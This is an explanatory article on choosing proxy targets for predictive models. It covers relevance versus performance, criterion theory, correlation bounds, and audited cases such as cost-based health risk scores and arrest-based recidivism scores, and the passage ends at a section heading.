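# Proxy Targets in Predictive Modelling: Choosing the Right Target and Predicting It Well

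## What is a proxy target, and in which two ways can it fail?

A proxy target is a recorded quantity that a predictive model learns to estimate in place of something that matters more but is missing from the data. Hospitals, courts, banks, schools and employers use predictive models to help decide whom to treat, release, lend to, tutor or hire. They often want to know something that no database records, such as how much care a patient needs or how well an applicant would do the job. The model's developers therefore choose a quantity that is recorded, or combine several, and hope that the result is close enough.

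Developers build a predictive model from a table of past cases, usually with one row per person. Some columns hold the *features*, written X, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as age, earlier diagnoses or exam marks. Another column holds the *target*, written Y, which the model learns to predict. A learning algorithm searches for a function f that turns the features in each row into a number close to that row's target. The developers can then apply f to new people whose features they know but whose targets are unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as learning patterns from a sample of a population and applying them to individuals from the same population.

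A flexible enough f could reproduce every target in the table and still predict badly for anyone outside it. So developers fit f on part of the table and hold out the rest as test data, where they compare its predictions with the recorded targets. *Performance* means how accurately the model predicts the target on the test data.

### Why the outcome that matters is missing

For some tasks, the data already include the right target. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2025) gives as examples the star rating of a product review and a patient's return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. But a student's wellbeing and an applicant's prospect of being a good employee are abstract concepts that nobody can measure directly. The *intended outcome*, written Y*, is whatever the decision-maker wants to know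 about each case, whether or not anyone has recorded it.

Abstractness is one reason for the gap, and the order of work is another. Traditionally, a researcher who wants to measure proficiency in mathematics defines it first, then designs a test, then collects the scores. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena et al., 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who started instead from whatever data they already had. A third reason is that the data contain an outcome only for the action that someone chose (Guerdan, Wu et al., 2023, *Ground(less) Truth*). For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

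The same paper lists some familiar substitutions. Developers predict the cost of care in place of medical need, re-arrest in place of recidivism, and a supervisor's review in place of job performance. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a health-care model that made the first substitution was racially biased.

### One step builds the target, another predicts it

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in the conference version of their paper, split the work into two steps and give each its own function. Their running example is long COVID. Health records have no column that settles whether a patient has the condition, but they do hold several *observed outcomes*, written U, that plausibly bear on it:

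- U₁: the diagnosis code U09.9 appears in the record;
- U₂: the patient reports symptoms four weeks after a positive COVID-19 diagnosis;
- U₃: the patient reports symptoms three months after it.

The developers first choose a rule g that combines some of these into a proxy target, Y = g(U). If they choose "U₁ or U₂", the rule labels every patient with the code, or with symptoms at four weeks, as having long COVID, and everyone else as not having it. A patient who is ill but has told no clinician gets the label "no long COVID". The developers then use a model f to predict Y from features X, such as the symptoms and medication during the original infection.

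Developers can test f on the data they have, but not g. To test f, they compare the prediction f(xᵢ) with the recorded yᵢ for each held-out row and average the errors. Testing g in the same way would require y*ᵢ, which no row contains. Performance concerns f, so a computer can check it routinely. *Relevance*, meaning how faithfully the proxy target represents the intended outcome, concerns g, and Guo and colleagues leave it to the judgement of people who know the field. To test g on data, developers have to collect new measurements of the intended outcome for at least some of the cases.

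*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a common shortcut in which a team chooses one reasonable proxy Y, treats it as if it were the true target Y*, and estimates the expected loss E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. The result can depend heavily on which proxy the team chose. It is also unclear how well a model should score on the proxy before a team accepts the model.

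Although the two steps are separate, g sets the task that f has to perform. Clinicians would like warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, twelve hours before it begins. Signals are sparse that early, so a model may predict sepsis badly. A target of six or three hours before onset is less relevant, but Guo and colleagues argue that the resulting model may be more useful on the ward because it is more reliable. The target's definition also determines how rare positive cases are. The 2025 version of Guo and colleagues' paper cites a comparison by Lauritsen and colleagues of four common ways to frame sepsis prediction, in which the ratio of positive to negative cases ranged from 1:15 to 1:750.

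### Four combinations, two failures

Suppose a university office wants to find students with mental-health problems and offer them therapy. It has a survey that asked students, among other things, whether they often worried about their mental health and whether they often bought groceries online. Either answer could serve as Y, and the model could predict either one well or badly. The setting comes from an experiment by Guo and colleagues on how people choose targets.

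| | The model predicts the target well | The model predicts the target poorly |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant target:** often worries about mental health | Most offers of therapy reach students who are struggling | Many struggling students get no offer, and many offers go to students who are fine |
| **Irrelevant target:** often buys groceries online | Offers go, reliably, to students who shop online | Offers do not even find the online shoppers |

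The lower-left cell is a failure of relevance because the model accurately predicts the wrong target. The upper-right cell is a failure of performance because the office has chosen the right target but the model's predictions are mostly wrong. Guo and colleagues call the two goals "predicting the right proxy" and "predicting the proxy right", and hold that a model that misses either one has low utility. Relevance and performance are both matters of degree, so real projects fall somewhere between the cells.

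The lower-left cell is dangerous because its test results can be identical to those of the upper-left. A held-out test compares the model's predictions with recorded answers about groceries, and the two agree closely. In either right-hand cell, developers can at least see that the model scores poorly. A team also can't count on relevant targets being easier to predict. In the survey behind this example, the models were relatively weak for outcomes relevant to mental health and relatively strong for irrelevant ones. Across the ten outcomes, the share of positive cases that the models identified ranged from 0.59 to 0.77.

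### How to measure performance

That share is one of several standard measures, which are easiest to understand from counts. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) contains a hypothetical table of 400 workers who took a test and later had their work rated. Of these, 65 performed unacceptably: 47 of the 100 with low test scores, 16 of the 200 with middling scores and 2 of the 100 with high scores. If an employer flags everyone with a low score as a likely poor performer, a "positive" case is a worker whose performance turns out to be unacceptable.

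| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all cases that are positive | 65 of 400, or 16% |
| Sensitivity (or recall) | The share of positive cases that the model flags | 47 of 65, or 72% |
| Specificity | The share of negative cases that the model leaves unflagged | 282 of 335, or 84% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged cases that are positive | 47 of 100, or 47% |
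| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The probability that a random positive case gets a higher risk score than a random negative case, with ties counting half | 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |

The list leaves out overall accuracy, the percentage of predictions that are correct, because when the base rate is low, a model can score well on it without flagging anyone. The employer's rule is right about 329 of the 400 workers, or 82%. An employer who flagged nobody would be right about 335, or 84%, but would catch no poor performers.

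Except for the base rate, which does not depend on the model, the first four measures depend on a *decision threshold*, the score above which the decision-maker acts on a case. If the employer lowers the threshold to include workers with middling test scores, sensitivity rises to 97%, while specificity drops to 29% and positive predictive value to 21%. The AUC stays at 0.81 because it measures how well the scores rank people, regardless of the threshold.

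### Two terms for the fit of the target

All these figures rely on the rating "unacceptable", but none of them shows whether the rating captures the concept it is meant to capture. The degree to which a measure does this is called its *construct validity*. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) traces the term to a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what researchers should investigate before they publish a test.

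*Label bias* is a systematic difference between the proxy target and the intended outcome. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term more narrowly, for proxies whose relation to the intended outcome differs systematically between groups of people. If male students admitted to worry less readily than female students with the same troubles, the survey answer would be biased in both senses. A model could predict the answers well for both sexes and still miss men who need help, and evaluating it against those same answers would not reveal the problem.

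Separating random error from systematic error matters in practice. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, argues that, given enough data, a noisy measure of job performance leads to the same choice of selection tests as a cleaner measure of the same thing. The noise shrinks the weight of every test in proportion, so the two formulas pick the same applicants. A systematic error remains however much data there is, because it changes what the formula predicts. Her argument concerns only who gets picked, so noise in the target can still make it harder to estimate how good the predictions are.

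### The criterion problem

Gottfredson was writing about a difficulty that personnel psychologists had known for decades as the "criterion problem". They used *criterion* to mean the outcome against which they check a selection test, so it corresponds to the target. In their 1926 handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, Walter Bingham and Max Freyd listed output, rate of advancement and length of service as aspects of success at work that employers could measure and use to check predictions. By Gottfredson's account, early employers had little trouble finding criteria, because accidents and staff turnover were already pressing problems, but they lacked predictors. By mid-century psychologists had run hundreds of studies of how well tests predicted criteria, and the results made it clear that they had taken far more care over the tests than over the criteria. Gottfredson quotes Robert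 Wherry's verdict of 1957, "We don't know what we are doing, but we are doing it very carefully". Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, had already complained that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but put little effort into constructing the criteria they used to do it.

The terms from this debate correspond closely to Y* and Y. In *Personnel selection*, Thorndike (1949) called "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" the "ultimate criterion". The *actual criterion* is the measure an organisation has available. *Evaluating Criterion*, a chapter of an open university textbook, describes the two as overlapping. *Criterion relevance* is the extent to which the actual criterion captures the ultimate one. *Criterion deficiency* is the part of the ultimate criterion that the measure leaves out, and *criterion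 contamination* is whatever the measure captures that is not part of the ultimate criterion.

Separating contamination from deficiency adds to the scheme of Guo and colleagues, because it divides low relevance into two faults that need different repairs. The US armed services long checked their aptitude tests against grades in military training, which were credible, reasonably reliable and available. The National Research Council found that these grades could have both faults. They rest largely on written tests, so they may reward verbal ability more than the job does (contamination). They may also leave out the handling of equipment (deficiency).

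Contamination does most harm when the features can predict it. A written aptitude test will predict written training grades partly because both draw on verbal skill, and that shared skill raises the model's measured performance without making it better at identifying good soldiers. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a more direct effect. A supervisor who knows that an employee scored high on a reasoning test may rate that employee's decisions more generously, so the score predicts the rating partly by influencing it.

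Gottfredson also distinguishes construct validity, which is whether a measure captures the kind of performance it claims to capture, from relevance, which is whether that kind of performance serves the organisation's goals. When Guo and colleagues discuss the relevance of a proxy target, they mean something closer to her construct validity. They take Y* as settled, but an employer can measure technical skill accurately and later discover that the work depended on getting along with customers.

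*The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) reviewed the field's work since 1917 and described a move away from "brute prediction" towards validating the criteria themselves. The military built new criteria. Its Job Performance Measurement Project developed at least sixteen types of measure, including work samples, computer simulations and several forms of rating. Most of the data scientists' difficulty arises because they seldom have the means to commission a new measure. Interviews by Guerdan and colleagues show them swapping and combining the outcomes they already have until one seems good enough, or sometimes giving up the project.

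## Why does each failure make a model less useful?

A poor target and poor predictions both lead to help going to the wrong people. To compare their effects, suppose the university office from the earlier example has therapy places for one student in ten and offers them to the students with the highest scores. The intended outcome Y* is each student's need for therapy. One reasonable measure of the model's usefulness is the average need of the students who get a place minus the average need of all students. This difference would be about zero if the office gave out places by lottery.

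The size of the difference depends on r(f,Y*), the correlation between the model's score and real need, the intended outcome. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly together). The correlation between the score and the proxy target, r(f,Y), can stand for performance, and the correlation between the proxy target and the intended outcome, r(Y,Y*), for relevance. The office's results don't depend directly on either of these two correlations.

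### What a score is worth when places are limited

Put the score and the need on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that the two are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average need changes in a straight line with the score. The gain follows in three steps:

1. Among students with a score of s, the average need is r(f,Y*) × s.
2. The office serves the share q of students whose scores exceed a cut-off z. Their average score is φ(z)/q, where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. (To average the scores in the upper tail, integrate s × φ(s) from z upwards, which gives φ(z), and divide by q.)
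3. The average need of the students served is therefore r(f,Y*) × φ(z)/q standard deviations above the average for all students.

When q is 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z)/q is 1.755. Suppose that need has a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10. A lottery would serve students with an average need of 50. A score that ranked students perfectly by need would raise the average to 67.6, and a score with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 58.8. The factor φ(z)/q falls sharply as a programme becomes less selective, from 2.67 when it serves 1% of candidates to 0.80 when it serves half and 0.20 when it serves 90%. When a programme takes nearly everyone, ranking candidates by need changes little about who is served.

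The formula comes from psychologists who wanted to know what a hiring test was worth. In 1928, Clark Hull judged a test by how much it reduced the typical error in predicting one person's performance. On his index, a test with a correlation of 0.5 is only 13% better than guessing the average for everyone, which made most tests look nearly worthless. In 1939, H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell instead published tables showing what share of the people an employer hired would succeed. If half of all applicants would succeed and the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, a test with a correlation of 0.20 raises the success rate among hires from 50% to 64%.

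Taylor and Russell's tables count every success as equal, however good the worker. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, avoided this by using a result from his 1946 paper about average performance. A test's correlation with performance equals the fraction of a perfect test's gain in average performance that the test delivers, so a correlation of 0.5 gives half that gain. Beaton and Barone (1981), in *The Usefulness of Selection Tests in College Admissions*, used the same result to show that random selection does not often match selection with even a fairly weak predictor. A low r(f,Y*) therefore makes a model less useful, but the model usually still has some value.

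Brogden's result requires the score and the outcome to have similarly shaped distributions and a straight-line relationship. Many outcomes, such as health-care costs, are far from normally distributed, so the factor of 1.755 is approximate. Brogden's 1949 coefficient measures the gain at one cut-off without those assumptions. Brogden's result also suits only programmes with a fixed number of places. When a decision-maker can act on any number of cases and has to weigh missed cases against false alarms, evaluators use net benefit instead.

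An analyst turns the gain into money by multiplying it by the standard deviation of the outcome in dollars. The psychologist John Hunter did this for the US Employment Service, which was considering referring applicants to employers in order of their aptitude test scores. He estimated that employers would gain about $80 billion a year. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, examined his inputs one at a time.

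| Input | Hunter | The committee's more cautious figures |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between test score and productivity | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of productivity, as a share of wages | 40% | 20% |
| φ(z)/q | 1.76, for 1 applicant placed in 10 | 1.40, for 1 applicant placed in 6 |
| Gain per worker, as a share of wages | 35% | 5.6% |

For one in six, the normal curve gives 1.50, not 1.40, which would make the committee's gain 6%. The committee cut the correlation partly because Hunter had compared the test with hiring at random, although many employers already had some way of choosing. If an employer's existing procedure has a correlation of 0.10 with productivity, and adding the test raises it to 0.30, the formula should use the difference, 0.20. The committee also noted that many of the applicants the service did not place would find work some other way. If nine in ten applicants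 end up in jobs, the gain drops to 0.8% of wages. The committee concluded that $1.5 billion to $10 billion was more plausible than $80 billion, and that even this would not be a gain for the whole economy, since the less able workers would go to other firms.

Similarly, if the university office's counsellors already notice many of the struggling students, the model is worth only what it adds to their judgement. For a given programme, though, the developers' choice of target changes r(f,Y*), but not the places, the students or the counsellors.

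### When the target is the only link

The office has no record of need, so it cannot calculate r(f,Y*). It knows r(f,Y) from the test data and may have a rough estimate of r(Y,Y*) from published research. To estimate r(f,Y*) from these two correlations, it must make an assumption about how the score's errors relate to the target's errors.

The simplest assumption is that the score carries no information about need beyond what the target carries. Take students with the same value of Y. If those with high scores need therapy no more and no less than those with low scores, the score is connected to need only through the target. Statisticians express this with the *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between the score and need that remains after they allow for Y:

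p = [r(f,Y*) − r(f,Y) × r(Y,Y*)] / √[(1 − r(f,Y)²) × (1 − r(Y,Y*)²)]

The partial correlation is zero exactly when the numerator is zero, which gives a product rule:

r(f,Y*) = r(f,Y) × r(Y,Y*)

Suppose one team predicts a barely relevant target very well, with a performance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.3. Another team predicts a highly relevant target badly, with a performance of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9. Both get a correlation of 0.27 between score and need, and at q = 10% both gain 0.47 standard deviations. A third team with 0.7 on each gets a correlation of 0.49 and gains 0.86 standard deviations, nearly twice as much. In Taylor and Russell's terms, about 69% of the students served by either of the first two teams would have above-average need, compared with 83% for the third.

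The product rule quantifies the claim by Guo and colleagues that a model has low utility if either its relevance or its performance is low. Neither correlation can exceed 1, so each limits the gain, however high the other is. If the team with a relevance of 0.3 perfected its model, its gain would rise only from 0.47 to 0.53. If it found a slightly better target, with a relevance of 0.4, and predicted it as well as before, the gain would be 0.63. Under this rule, a given improvement raises the gain most when it is made to the weaker of the two correlations.

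When relevance is low, a team's work on the model visibly improves the test results but has almost no benefit in the therapy office.

### When the target is the intended outcome plus noise

When the target's errors are random, a score can track need more closely than the target does, which the product rule does not allow. Suppose that students answer a question about their distress honestly, but their answers vary with their mood that morning. A model that predicts the answers from sleep, missed classes and earlier counselling cannot predict these moods, so it can only learn the part of the answers that reflects real distress. Its score may therefore be a better guide to a student's need than the student's own answer.

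To see by how much, write the target as Y = Y* + N, where the noise N is unrelated both to need and to the features. Let Y* have a variance of 1 and N a variance of v, so that Y has a variance of 1 + v. The noise does not move with the score, so the score's covariance with Y equals its covariance with Y*. The only effect of the noise is to make Y more spread out, which shrinks the correlation:

- r(f,Y) = r(f,Y*) / √(1 + v)
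- r(Y,Y*) = 1 / √(1 + v)

Dividing the first line by the second gives

r(f,Y*) = r(f,Y) / r(Y,Y*)

Relevance is now in the denominator. If a model's correlation with the target is 0.3 and the target's correlation with need is 0.6, the model's correlation with need is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and the office would gain 0.88 standard deviations. The product rule would give a correlation of 0.18 and a gain of 0.32 from the same two figures.

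A good model can therefore look poor in this test. Even a score that matched need perfectly would reach only 0.6, because the features cannot predict the rest of the target. The team should compare its 0.3 with 0.6 rather than with 1.

Charles Spearman described this shrinkage in 1904, and psychologists call it *attenuation*. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* covers the general case, where independent errors in both quantities make the observed correlation smaller than the true one. Spearman's full correction adjusts for errors in both quantities, but the office should correct only for errors in the target, because it has to choose students using the score it has, errors included. Collecting the same kind of answers from ten times as many students would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise, but would not raise it.

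*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves a related result about the choice of features. If the target equals the intended outcome plus independent noise, the best possible prediction of the target differs from the best possible prediction of the intended outcome only by a constant, so the two rank everyone in the same order. Adding a feature that improves the best possible prediction of the target therefore cannot make it a worse prediction of the intended outcome. This agrees with Gottfredson's argument about noisy measures of job performance.

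Developers have an obvious reason to like the correction, because dividing by a number below 1 always makes the model look better. Hunter's correlation of 0.5 already included corrections for unreliable measures of job performance and for the narrow range of workers in the studies, and the committee accepted neither. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also doubt that the errors are usually random. They write that studies in several fields have found patterns in the errors, although researchers often assume random noise. Arrests, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

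Random noise sometimes can't fully explain why a target differs from the intended outcome. The team with a performance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.3 would get a corrected correlation of 3, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. A model can predict the target better than the intended outcome predicts it only if the features also predict something else in the target, known in the criterion problem as contamination.

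### How far performance and relevance can mislead

The two rules give different answers because they make different assumptions about the partial correlation p. Rearranging its definition gives a formula that covers every case:

r(f,Y*) = r(f,Y) × r(Y,Y*) + p × √[(1 − r(f,Y)²) × (1 − r(Y,Y*)²)]

The product rule sets p to 0. In the example with random noise, p is about 0.42, because among students who gave the same answer, those with higher scores need more help.

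It can also be negative. The military aptitude test and the training grades both depend on verbal skill. Suppose two recruits have the same grade but very different test scores. The recruit with the higher score probably owes more of the grade to verbal skill and less to handling the equipment, and so may be worse at the job. The test is then less useful than the product rule predicts.

Since p always lies between −1 and 1, the formula also sets the limits of what is possible:

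| Performance r(f,Y) | Relevance r(Y,Y*) | Lowest possible r(f,Y*) | Product rule | Highest possible r(f,Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, derives the same limits from geometry. Each standardised variable is an arrow of length 1, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. If the score has a correlation of 0.9 with the target, their arrows are about 26 degrees apart. If need has a correlation of 0.3 with the target, their arrows are about 73 degrees apart. The angle between score and need can then be anything from about 47 degrees, when they lie on the same side of the target, to about 98 degrees, when they lie on opposite sides. The correlation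 between score and need can therefore be anything from 0.69 down to −0.15.

A negative correlation means that the office would do better to choose students by lottery. At the lower limit in the first row of the table, the students it served would have an average need for therapy about a quarter of a standard deviation below that of all students, even though the model had a correlation of 0.9 with its target.

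Sign reversals of this kind occur in real data. Langford, Schwertman and Owens found one in the New York Yankees' batting records, according to a column published by Good Morning America. Players who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and players with more base hits tended to hit more home runs, yet players who hit more triples tended to hit fewer home runs. A scout who wanted home runs, used base hits as the proxy target and picked players by their triples would have tended to choose players who hit fewer home runs.

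The same three statisticians proved that if the squares of two positive correlations add up to more than 1, the third correlation must also be positive, which rules out such reversals. A model with a performance of 0.9 therefore needs a target with a relevance above 0.44 to be certain of doing better than a lottery. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, extended this by asking which pairs of correlations guarantee a given level of the third. The limits above imply that if performance and relevance are equal, both must be at least 0.87 to guarantee a correlation of 0.5 with the intended outcome. Few projects that predict human behaviour come close to 0.87 on either measure.

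A model reaches either limit only if the errors of the score and the errors of the target line up perfectly, and most models will fall between the limits. The width of the range still matters in practice, because without some measurement of need, the office can't tell where in the range its own model falls.

### Why only one of the failures shows up in testing

In the earlier example, one team has a performance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.3, and the other has the two figures reversed. Their models are equally useful under the product rule, but the first team's test report shows a correlation of 0.9 and the second's shows 0.3. A manager who compared the reports would approve the first model and send the second back.

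The test data contain no Y*, so developers can calculate r(f,Y) but not r(Y,Y*) or r(f,Y*), however large the test is. Strong test results are therefore not enough to claim that a model validly predicts the intended outcome, as Guerdan and colleagues point out in *Ground(less) Truth*.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues find the same problem with individual features. Developers can compute from their data how a feature relates to the proxy target after controlling for the other features. To know how it relates to the intended outcome, they usually have to make assumptions about how the proxy came about. This matters because, when the errors in the proxy are systematic, adding a feature can raise r(f,Y) while lowering r(f,Y*).

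Teams get a chance to repair the failure that testing reveals. Guo and colleagues describe a fictional data scientist who builds a model to warn of sepsis. He and the clinicians have agreed on a target, a set of sepsis-indicating events within a six-hour window. The model performs poorly and raises too many false alerts, so he tries other methods, and when those fail, the group goes back to its list of possible targets. If the first target had been irrelevant but easy to predict, the same evaluation would have given them no reason to reconsider it.

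A test correlation as low as 0.3 may mean that the features contain little information about need, in which case the team should look for better features or give up. It may also mean that the target is noisy and the model is already good, in which case giving up would discard a useful model. The team can't tell which is true from the test data alone. The office can find out by measuring need directly in a true-outcome sample, for instance by having a clinician interview a few hundred randomly chosen students. It can then calculate r(f,Y*) without relying on the product rule or the noise correction.

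## What happens when the wrong target is predicted well?

Outsiders rarely have the data to check a commercial model against the intended outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such data for a score that American health systems used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

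Health systems wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, and assumed these were the patients who most needed care. The manufacturer used total medical spending in the coming year as the proxy target for need. Its model predicted this spending from the previous year's insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. It did not use race as a feature. The health system in the study automatically identified patients as candidates for the programme if their predicted spending was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

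### Accurate about cost, misleading about illness

The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's score with that patient's later costs and health.

The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an evaluator who checked only its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

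At the same score, however, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. A count of conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier clinical research links a blood pressure gap of this size to a 7.6% difference in death rates, and a blood sugar gap of this size to a 30% difference.

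The model could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that practical barriers, such as transport and child care, contribute to the gap, as do distrust and discrimination. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

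To estimate how this affected access, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure is better read as a measure of the score's bias than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the swaps bring in sick Black patients from below the cut-off but no sick White patients, and they use patients' actual health, which a model can only predict.

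### The same patients, three targets

The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained each model on two-thirds of the data, again without race. In the remaining third, they looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

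| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points on the first three measures, so any of them would have looked like a reasonable product. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. The 26.7% figure is a more realistic guide to what changing the target can do than the 46.5% figure, because it comes from a model that predicted illness in advance.

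A team that tested each model only against its own target would have seen 21.5% for avoidable cost, 16.5% for total cost and 14.8% for chronic conditions, and might have dropped the chronic conditions model as the weakest. These figures are not really comparable, partly because a few patients account for a large part of all spending, while chronic conditions are more widely spread. They also don't show which target comes closest to need.

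The manufacturer's choice of cost as the target was common in its industry. The programmes were partly meant to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used models, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A health system that consulted the comparison would have learned which model best predicted cost, even though cost was the wrong target.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of cost and health, but kept the same features and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The audited scores date from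 2013 to 2015, and when the paper appeared, Obermeyer and colleagues were already working with the manufacturer to bring better health measures into a future version of the algorithm.

### How a record comes to differ from the outcome

Health-care costs diverged from need because some patients received less care than others for the same illness. Guerdan and colleagues use the name *target variable bias* for systematic gaps between a proxy target and the intended outcome, and trace them to five sources:

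- *Outcome measurement error*: the recorded quantity differs systematically from the one that matters, as cost does from need.
- *Selective labels*: the data lack an outcome for some people because of the decision they received, as with the bank's rejected loan applicants.
- *Selection bias*: past decision-makers treated some kinds of people differently, so the recorded outcomes contain too many of some groups and too few of others.
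- *Confounding*: something missing from the data, such as a test result that only the doctor saw, influenced both the past decision and the outcome.
- *Intervention effects*: the past decision changed the outcome, as when treatment prevents the illness that a model is supposed to predict.

Measurement error can affect any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision influences the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it.

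Using arrest as a stand-in for offending introduces measurement error. Courts use risk scores that predict re-arrest, although they want to know about re-offending. Members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, so researchers have often checked the scores against arrests for violent crime, which they regarded as the least biased record. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, and police had recorded each person as either Black or White.

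Police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders, the opposite of the gap for drug offences. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and narrow for murder (73% against 67%). Much of the overall gap came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender.

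Suppose two people, one in Memphis and one in Nashville, each have a 50% chance of committing an assault. Victims in the United States reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019. If that rate holds in both cities, the chance of an assault that leads to an arrest is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.26, or 5%, in Memphis and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.54, or 11%, in Nashville. A model that estimated the risk of re-arrest perfectly would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as dangerous.

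Risk scores use a defendant's criminal history as a feature, and that history depends on the same policing as the target does. Someone who lives where police make many arrests is likely to have more past arrests and more future ones. Criminal history therefore helps to predict the error in the target as well as the offending, much as verbal skill linked the military aptitude test to the training grades.

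Fogliato and colleagues are cautious about the causes. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or communities that distrust the police may cooperate less. Some of the variation could come from agencies that report only incidents that led to an arrest. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the estimated effect of the offender's race depended on the sample. A developer therefore can't repair the target by adding a fixed correction for race.

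### When nobody looked for the outcome

A diagnosis gets into the record only if a doctor looks for the illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure both the target and the features imperfectly, and that models trained on these data can reproduce and even magnify the health system's existing errors.

*Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found, for example, that strokes in Florida's emergency departments were roughly twice as likely to go unrecognised in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because physicians tested Black patients less often. The researchers could detect missed strokes because a stroke can be inferred afterwards, even when the first diagnosis was wrong.

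Suppose two groups are identical except that doctors miss 10 of every 100 strokes in the first and 20 of every 100 in the second. If developers label every undiagnosed patient as healthy, the data will contain 90 strokes in the first group for every 80 in the second, and the model will learn that the second group has a lower risk. Doctors who follow the model's advice may then test that group even less. Developers could instead leave out untested patients, but the model would then learn only from people whom doctors already suspected of having a stroke.

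Heart attacks pose a similar problem. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) treats defining a heart attack as a question about data, because a developer must choose a recorded variable to stand for it. That variable could be the level of troponin, a protein measured in the blood, or a particular change in the heart's electrical trace. He says up to 90% of emergency department tests for blocked heart arteries are wasted, yet missed heart attacks remain the leading subject of malpractice claims. The records therefore include many results from patients who did not need the test and lack results for some who did.

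### When the target is someone's past judgement

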